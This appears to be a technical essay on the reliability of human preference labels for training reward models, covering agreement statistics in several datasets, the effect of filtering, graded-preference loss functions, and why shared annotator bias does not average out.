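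Bunching at the ends of the scale loses less information than the bunching in coherence scores. With 85% of ratings at the ends, the entropy can be as high as 1.70 bits, compared with about 1.1 bits for whole-number scores that average 3.64. Switching to two answers lost at most 0.7 bits per rating, and probably much less, since some of that entropy would have been error. The switch was sensible if the questions really do fall into two groups. If the raters were just reluctant to use the middle of the scale, better descriptions of the middle scores might have been worth trying first.

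#### High agreement with a kappa near zero

*VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of AI-generated videos. Before the main work, raters scored five aspects of each video as bad, average or good in two trials. In the second trial, which used 100 videos, Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) was 0.088 for visual quality and −0.089 for factual consistency. Zero means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict.

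Yet the raters gave matching scores for visual quality 79% of the time and for factual consistency 73% of the time. Both facts can be true if almost every video got the same score. If the match rate counts pairs of raters, and the raters used only two of the three scores, about 86% of the visual quality ratings must have been the same score. Two people who each gave that score 86% of the time without watching the videos would match about three-quarters of the time.

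The scores in this trial carried almost no information about differences among the 100 videos, perhaps because the videos hardly differed, so the trial does not show that people can't judge video quality. In the first trial, with 30 videos, the kappas for the same two aspects were 0.37 and 0.27. Agreement may also have been better in the full dataset, where He et al. say that scores were balanced for every aspect except the amount of movement. But 20 raters scored its 33,600 videos, each scoring 1,000 to 2,000, or about one rater per video, so there is little overlap from which to measure agreement.

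In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) cite the low kappas as evidence that the middle scores on a rating scale are ambiguous, and they recommend pass-or-fail judgements instead. Bunching is a more likely explanation for the low kappas on visual quality and factual consistency. In their test, five annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 when they passed or failed single videos and 0.35 when they compared two videos. This is some evidence that passing or failing a video is easier than choosing between similar ones, but it isn't evidence against graded scores, because the test did not include any.

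### Agreement in datasets from 2025 and 2026

Reported agreement is often much higher for more recent datasets, but the figures usually come from small trials or from ratings that the researchers had already filtered.

HelpSteer3-Preference is the largest successor to HelpSteer2, with 40,476 comparisons. Annotators graded the strength of their preference on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Wang and colleagues recruited specialists for some of the work, including people with science degrees for scientific questions and software engineers for code.

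| Subset | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Languages other than English | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The kappa of 0.89, which at face value means about 1.6 bits per comparison, was calculated after filtering. The researchers again kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped any pair on which those three differed by more than 2. If annotators had chosen among the six options at random, the pairs with three ratings within this limit would still have had a kappa of 0.83. Only 28% of pairs would have passed, so the share of pairs a filter removes is more informative than the kappa of the pairs that remain.

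The real annotators were surely much better than random, but we can't conclude from these kappas that specialists agree as well as general annotators do, because the same limit on disagreement applied to all four subsets. This limit also helps explain why the multilingual subset has the lowest kappa. Its preferences were milder and so varied less, while the typical error, calculated as for HelpSteer2, is about 0.7 points in both the multilingual and general subsets.

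*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the successor to VideoScore, shows how much a more varied set of items can raise agreement. The team sorted more than 20 models into four tiers, from poor to nearly perfect, and for each prompt used videos from ten models chosen to balance the tiers. Fifteen trained annotators scored three aspects of each video from 1 to 5. In two trials of 30 videos each, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Better training may also have raised agreement, and 30 videos are too few for a precise estimate.

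The labels in the final dataset come partly from an AI model. He and colleagues had the model score each video after reading the annotators' comments but not their scores. In a check of 14,853 scores, the model matched the human exactly 32% of the time and was 2 points away 14% of the time. When the two scores were 2 points apart, the researchers averaged them. The published alphas describe agreement between people, so they don't directly measure the reliability of the labels that trained the reward model.

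Researchers can also collect more ratings of disputed items instead of removing them. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of whether video generators can predict how a scene will develop, assigned extra annotators whenever the first scores were too far apart, so that each disputed video had at least four ratings. Afterwards, the alpha for the overall score was 0.744, and the reliability of the averaged scores was 0.936. By the bell-curve formula, one annotator's score then carries roughly 1.0 bit and the average roughly 2.0 bits. Reporting only the reliability of the average would make the individual annotators seem far more reliable than they were.

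#### Expert labels

Even experts' labels can be very noisy when the choices are hard. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports written by AI systems. The researchers deliberately paired reports that were both good. At least three experts judged each pair, and the guidelines encouraged them to spend an average of 10 to 15 minutes on each one.

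To qualify, an expert had to match the researchers' verdict on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Lv and colleagues also reviewed any batch with a Fleiss' kappa below 0.4. The two standards are nearly equivalent, because a kappa of 0.4 corresponds to an accuracy of 82% if experts make independent errors and each report is equally likely to be better. An expert who only just meets the 80% standard provides 0.28 bits per comparison. The majority verdict of three such experts is right 90% of the time and provides about 0.52 bits. These are minimum standards, so the actual labels may well be more accurate.

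#### Estimating each annotator's accuracy

When a dataset has several labels per item, researchers can estimate each annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, did this for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. They reduced every judgement to a preference for the first answer, a preference for the second, or a tie. Their method estimates the true label for each pair from all the votes, uses those labels to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, and then re-estimates the labels with more weight on accurate annotators. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

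Huang and colleagues' reliability score is an accuracy averaged over the three true labels, so random guessing would score 0.33. The mean was 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2. If the three labels are equally common and errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, these means correspond to 0.29 and 0.24 bits per comparison, out of a possible 1.58. The bit values are calculated here, not taken from the paper.

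HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first rating listed for each answer as coming from one person, the second from another, and so on. This gave six artificial annotators with accuracies between 0.479 and 0.699. Each combines ratings from many of the project's roughly 1,000 annotators, so the range is weak evidence of how much individuals differ. If the later positions hold mainly the extra ratings of disputed answers, their accuracies would also be low because those answers were harder to judge.

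The method classified 29% of the pairs in MultiPref and 32% of those in HelpSteer2 as ties, whereas counting all votes equally gave about 12% for both. Annotators may therefore have no shared preference on nearly a third of the pairs. More careful annotators could help a company recognise these ties, but could not tell it which answer to favour.

### Disagreement as a record of taste

Some of the disagreement in these datasets may reflect real differences in taste. Wang and colleagues explain that they allowed helpfulness scores to differ by up to 2 points since annotators may disagree because of individual preferences, not only because someone misunderstood the task.

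Filtering by agreement is most likely to remove the answers that divide people most. An answer with scores of 2, 3 and 4 stays in the dataset, while one that two people love and one hates may be dropped. If that disagreement was a matter of taste, the reward model will learn mostly from answers on which people roughly agree but will still have to score divisive ones. Similarly, when accuracy is estimated from other people's votes, an annotator who consistently prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones will look inaccurate, even if she never makes a mistake about her own preferences. Huang and colleagues say that their estimated preference is a statistical summary, not meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but training on it still favours the majority.

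In HelpSteer2's first ratings, annotators agreed about as much on correctness (kappa 0.472) as on helpfulness (0.465). Correctness is closer to a matter of fact, so one might expect more agreement on it if much of the disagreement were about taste. The similar kappas could therefore mean that taste played only a small part. But they could also mean that annotators hardly distinguished the two attributes, as their correlated errors suggest, in which case the comparison can't be used to judge the role of taste.

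Asking the same annotators to score some answers again would provide better evidence, as it did in the study of faces. If HelpSteer2's annotators had a test-retest reliability of 0.8 for helpfulness, their initial kappa of 0.465 would mean that about a third of the variance was personal but stable (including differences in severity). A rating would then carry 1.16 bits about the annotator's own opinion and 0.45 bits about the opinion that annotators share.

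A company that wants one score for everyone may choose to average over such differences. But it can't measure them, or change its mind later, unless it keeps the ratings it filters out and a record of who gave them. MultiPref gives each annotator an anonymous identifier, which takes almost no effort and also lets researchers correct for differences in annotators' severity.

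## Whether graded labels make better reward models

Annotators should provide more information per comparison if they report how much better an answer is, not only which answer is better. Suppose the true differences between pairs of answers follow a bell curve and one graded comparison has a reliability of 0.5. By the methods used earlier, the direction alone carries 0.28 bits about the true difference, and a six-point grade carries about 0.47. Developers often discard the grade, though this loses something only if training can use it. For example, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated the two strongest as the same and dropped the rest.

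### How a grade enters training

When annotators score single answers, training usually fits the reward model to the score itself by minimising the squared error, (r − s)², where s is the annotators' score and r is the model's prediction.

For comparisons, let d be the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other one, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d) is the probability of the annotators' choice, and the loss for a plain choice is

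−log σ(d)

A grade m, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", can enter as a margin or as a weight:

Margin: −log σ(d − m)

Weight: −m · log σ(d)

The margin comes from Meta's Llama 2 team. Wang and colleagues introduced the weight, which has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the data. The table shows the slope of each loss, calculated from the formulas, which is how hard the loss pushes the two scores apart.

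| Model's current gap d | Grade m | Plain choice | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

If the model ranks a "much better" pair in badly the wrong order, adding a margin barely changes the gradient, because the plain loss already has a gradient close to its maximum. Weighting the loss triples the gradient. If the model already ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3, the margin loss has a much larger gradient than the plain or weighted loss.

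Neither version tells the model how large the gap should be. If annotators always prefer the same answer, both losses keep falling as the gap grows, whatever the grade. Liu and colleagues instead convert the grade to a number z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 if the first answer is "slightly better", and use

−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

where d is now the first answer's score minus the second's. With z at 0.75, this loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, and a larger gap makes it worse.

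All of these losses require somebody to choose the numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead learns the thresholds between grades along with the scores, and reports that this captures preference strength better than fitting thresholds to a finished model. It also points out that the standard test of reward models checks only whether the preferred answer gets the higher score, so a model can pass without having learned anything about preference strength.

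### Scores and preferences for the same answers

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared these losses on matched data. Annotators scored both answers to each prompt, then chose among six grades of preference, with no option for a tie. Before any filtering, agreement on the preferences was 0.489, measured by weighted kappa. The researchers then kept the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs whose judgements were still too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average preference rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

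The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs the model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Training data and loss | From the base model | After training on helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 | – |
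| Five attribute scores, squared error | 92.4 | – |
| Plain choices | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices with a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Most of these gaps are too small to interpret, because a gap of 0.3 or 0.6 points could easily come from chance. If exactly one of two models is right on 6% of the prompts, the random choice of prompts gives the gap between their scores a standard error of about 0.45 points. The researchers also tried three learning rates and up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the best RewardBench score. When they retrained their 93.7 model without 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the test, it scored 93.3.

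The advantage of weights over plain choices is more credible because it was similar in both columns, at 1.2 and 1.0 points. But as Wang and colleagues note, annotators make fewer mistakes about large differences, so the weights also shift training towards more accurate labels. The advantage therefore does not show that the model learned how much better one answer is than another.

Combining ratings for five attributes did no better on RewardBench than using helpfulness alone. The five-attribute score even had an advantage, because the researchers searched a grid of about four million combinations of weights for the one that did best on RewardBench itself. The extra attributes could still be useful to someone who wants to control an answer's length or complexity, which RewardBench does not measure.

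#### Does a comparison add anything to two scores?

Comparisons may detect differences too fine for a five-point scale, since annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs they rated equally helpful, but the lack of a tie option weakens this evidence. If annotators had tossed coins to choose between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators would all agree on a quarter of the pairs. With five annotators, the three judgements that the researchers kept would always match. If a fifth of the pairs had five annotators and the rest had three, coin tosses would produce a preference in 40% of pairs. The guidelines also told annotators to choose the shorter answer if everything else was equal, which would create agreement without any difference in helpfulness.

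The training results are better evidence. Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness scores into preferences by subtracting one from the other. They then trained a chatbot on these preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, this chatbot won 32.6% of the time, while one trained on real preferences won 40.4%. The standard errors were below 2 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the gap, though differences between training runs might.

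Using the strength of people's preferences made no visible difference in the same test. Chatbots trained with plain choices won 40.4% of the time, compared with 41.1% for those trained with margins and 41.0% for those trained with weights. Asking people to compare the answers seems to have mattered more than asking how much better one was.

Filtering out pairs with widely spread judgements may also have helped, even though it makes agreement figures misleading. When the researchers kept those pairs, the reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the judgements instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3.

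### When finer grades must help

Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades help, provided that the average label for every pair of answers equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If 80% of people prefer it, the labels must average 0.8, whether annotators choose from two numbers or five.

Their loss is linear in the label, so every scale that meets the condition leads to the same best model with unlimited data. With limited data, the variance of the labels matters. In the 80% example, a plain choice is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. With a tie option at 0.5, annotators could reach the same average by answering 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise, which would reduce the variance to 0.06. With labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the variance could be as low as 0.01.

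The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower values give a better guarantee that a model will do as well on new data as on its training data. The complexity is never higher with grades that meet the condition than with plain choices, but it can be the same, for example if annotators use only the two ends of the scale. The theorem also doesn't imply that five grades always beat three.

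Real grades may well fail the condition. Plain choices meet it if annotators are a random sample of the population and report their own preferences. Grades meet it only if "slightly better" corresponds to the number the developer assigns to it. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would prefer the correct one, so the label should be close to 1, but a sensible annotator would call it "slightly better", which gives a label of 0.75. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* reserve "slightly better" for differences that are minor "or a matter of personal preference", so the grade combines the size of a difference with the share of people who would notice or care.

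The condition can also fail if annotators' standards drift. If they gradually become more willing to say "much better", the average grade for the same pair changes even though their plain choices do not. If annotators favour long answers more than the wider population does, the condition fails for both plain choices and grades. Individual differences between annotators do no harm if they cancel out on average. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This would keep the definition constant but require annotators to guess other people's opinions.

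Their experiments test the method in a setting built to satisfy the condition. They simulated labels with a large reward model, trained two small models on those labels five times each, and tested the trained models on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

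Most of the gain comes from allowing a tie. However, in a second experiment with a fixed number of training pairs, making between a quarter and three-quarters of them ties changed RewardBench accuracy by −1.2 to +1.7 points, with no clear pattern. Neither experiment used human annotators, so the gains are closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

### Trade-offs that choices cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that plain choices lack information developers need. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts, with the first better on a medical question and the second better on a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the poem, but both would choose the same answer to each prompt. Their data would be identical, so any training method would have to pick the same chatbot for both, and it would be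 the wrong chatbot for one of them.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that choices contain no errors. The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength of preference from errors and disagreements, since people choose less consistently when two answers are close. Whitfill and Slocum reply that consistency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would choose an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, or safe medical advice over dangerous advice, but the two improvements are not equally valuable. This is a strong objection, and it applies equally to labels that represent the share of people who prefer an answer.

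Ordinary grades solve only part of the problem. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", four trivial improvements still outweigh one vital correction. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. They divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation and trained on

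(r₁ − r₂ − w)²

where w is the amount the person would pay to get the first answer instead of the second. They prove that with enough data this finds the best chatbot, assuming that the amounts measure value accurately. Nobody actually paid, and the five people's valuations may differ from the developer's. The labelers said that naming an amount took them only 6–10% longer than making a plain choice.

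In the most direct test, people labeled three prompts with both amounts and plain choices, then chose between two chatbots that differed only on those prompts. Training on amounts selected the chatbot they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO on plain choices. The two methods selected different chatbots in only 48 cases, so plain choices were usually enough.

Ordinary chatbot training gave weaker evidence. The argument for measuring importance is stronger than the evidence that this method improves chatbots. On new pairs, the chatbot trained on amounts favoured the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and the one trained on choices 51.1%, so both were close to guessing. Weighting the pairs by the amounts raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, their win rates against GPT-4 were 5.9% and 3.8%, a difference of about ten prompts,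 which could be chance.

### The cost of unknown thresholds

Ratings of single answers have another disadvantage if the aim is a precise ranking. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies raters who agree about quality and never make mistakes. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and each rater gives a thumbs up to every item above a personal threshold that nobody else knows. A rater can separate two items only if her threshold lies between them.

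If 100 items have qualities drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours are about 0.01 apart on average, but the closest two are typically about 0.0001 apart. If raters' thresholds are spread over the same range, about one rater in 10,000 can separate that pair. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of n items requires a number of raters proportional to n², whereas sorting by comparisons takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 raters or about 660 comparisons.

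Longer scales help only a little. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so it requires a quarter as many raters as a two-point scale, which has one. The number of raters required rises if the thresholds are in the wrong place. By the paper's formula, it doubles if all the items are in the top half of the range but raters' thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range. Something similar could happen as chatbots improve and nearly every answer is good.

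The gap between ratings and comparisons is probably smaller in practice, because the theorem assumes that comparisons are always right, even for almost identical items, whereas real annotators often disagree about close pairs. A reward model also rarely needs a perfect ranking, and a number of raters proportional to the number of items is enough to place each item within a few ranks of its true position. The theorem does not apply to graded comparisons, which let a rater say which item is better whatever her thresholds for the grades.

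### Training that allows for unreliable raters

Training can also account for how each rater uses the scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let eight participants choose their own scales for rating clips of simulated robots. The participants rated 100 clips per task, on scales with between 4 and 12 points. To train a reward model, the method repeatedly takes one clip from each point on a participant's scale, ranks the clips by the model's scores, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between those ranks and the participant's ratings. The method needs only the order of the points, so the developer does not have to decide what each rating means.

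The baseline was an earlier method that assigns each point a fixed range of scores and pulls every clip towards the middle of its range. Robots trained with the new method learned faster and performed better on both tasks (p < 0.006). The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so the study shows how to handle personal scales but not how to combine them into one model for everybody. The results also offer little evidence about text.

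Huang and colleagues do combine annotators, by estimating each person's accuracy and the most likely label for each pair. They then drop probable ties and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With their scaling coefficient set to 1, a pair gets a weight of about 0.51 if five equally reliable people vote 3 to 2, and 0.88 if the vote is unanimous. They applied this to DPO and two similar methods, using two datasets, two chatbots and three measures of success. Results improved in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly.

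Ten of the 15 significant gains involved SimPO, a variant of DPO that had sometimes made the chatbots much worse without the correction. For ordinary DPO with Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. It reached 37.5% with better labels alone and 35.8% with the weights alone, so most of the gain came from working out which raters were probably right and discarding ties. The method reduces every grade to a preference for one response or a tie, so these results do not show that preference strength is useful.

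#### Dropping unreliable questions

A developer can also remove questions that produce unreliable answers. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, work with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. An AI judge checked each of 16 answers against every criterion five times. The variance of its verdicts has two parts:

variance of verdicts = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

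where q is the probability that the judge says yes for a given answer. Real differences between answers, as the judge sees them, produce the variance of q, and the judge's inconsistency produces the rest. The method drops a criterion if it is unlikely that differences between answers account for at least half of the variance in the five-verdict averages. That is a lenient standard, since a criterion can meet it even if a single verdict has a reliability of only 0.17.

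The baseline averaged the same number of verdicts but kept every criterion. Across five test sets, dropping unreliable criteria raised the average score from 30.6% to 33.7% for a small chatbot and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a larger one. The gains over the best rival method were 1.6 and 1.9 points. This filter could remove an important safety rule only because every current answer obeys it, so developers can mark such criteria as protected.

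### Why noise averages out and shared bias does not

A reward model can be more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. Suppose that one answer in each of 1,000 pairs contains an arithmetic mistake, and annotators choose the correct answer 70% of the time. If a model learns only whether mistakes are good or bad, about 700 labels count against mistakes and 300 count in favor of them. The model learns the right rule and can then apply it without the lapses of attention that made annotators wrong 30% of the time. With only 25 labels, the majority would still favor the right rule 98% of the time. Real models need far more labels because they have to learn many rules at once, but they can surpass their annotators in the same way. They don't need several ratings of the same answer, because different answers provide evidence about the same rule.

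Liu and colleagues compare annotation to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The average was close because some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors mostly canceled out. If a thick coat had made the ox look 100 pounds heavier to everybody, the average would have been about 100 pounds too high, however many people guessed.

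If all annotators overrate long answers by 0.2 points, more ratings will not reduce that error, and a reward model will learn the preference for length just as it learns the annotators' other preferences.

A bias averages out if it is unrelated to anything the model can detect in the answers. In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. If the order of presentation caused this difference, and the order was random, the difference would act as noise, because a reward model that scores each answer separately isn't given the order. But if stronger chatbots had supplied the second answer more often, the preference would be justified. Similarly, a lenient annotator adds only noise if she rates a random mix of answers, but creates a bias if she mostly rates one chatbot's answers.

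Methods that reward consistency cannot remove a bias that raters share. Huang and colleagues' method rates an annotator as reliable even when the annotator shares the majority's bias. Yin and colleagues found that removing the randomness from an AI judge's output could make its verdicts more stable, but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

A shared bias can even improve a reward model's test results if the test labels have the same bias. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the hardest part of RewardBench. The Skywork model was ahead by at most 2.2 points where humans had supplied the right answers, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. Its training data appears to have included judgements by GPT-4, so it may have learned to predict GPT-4's judgements, including the mistaken ones.
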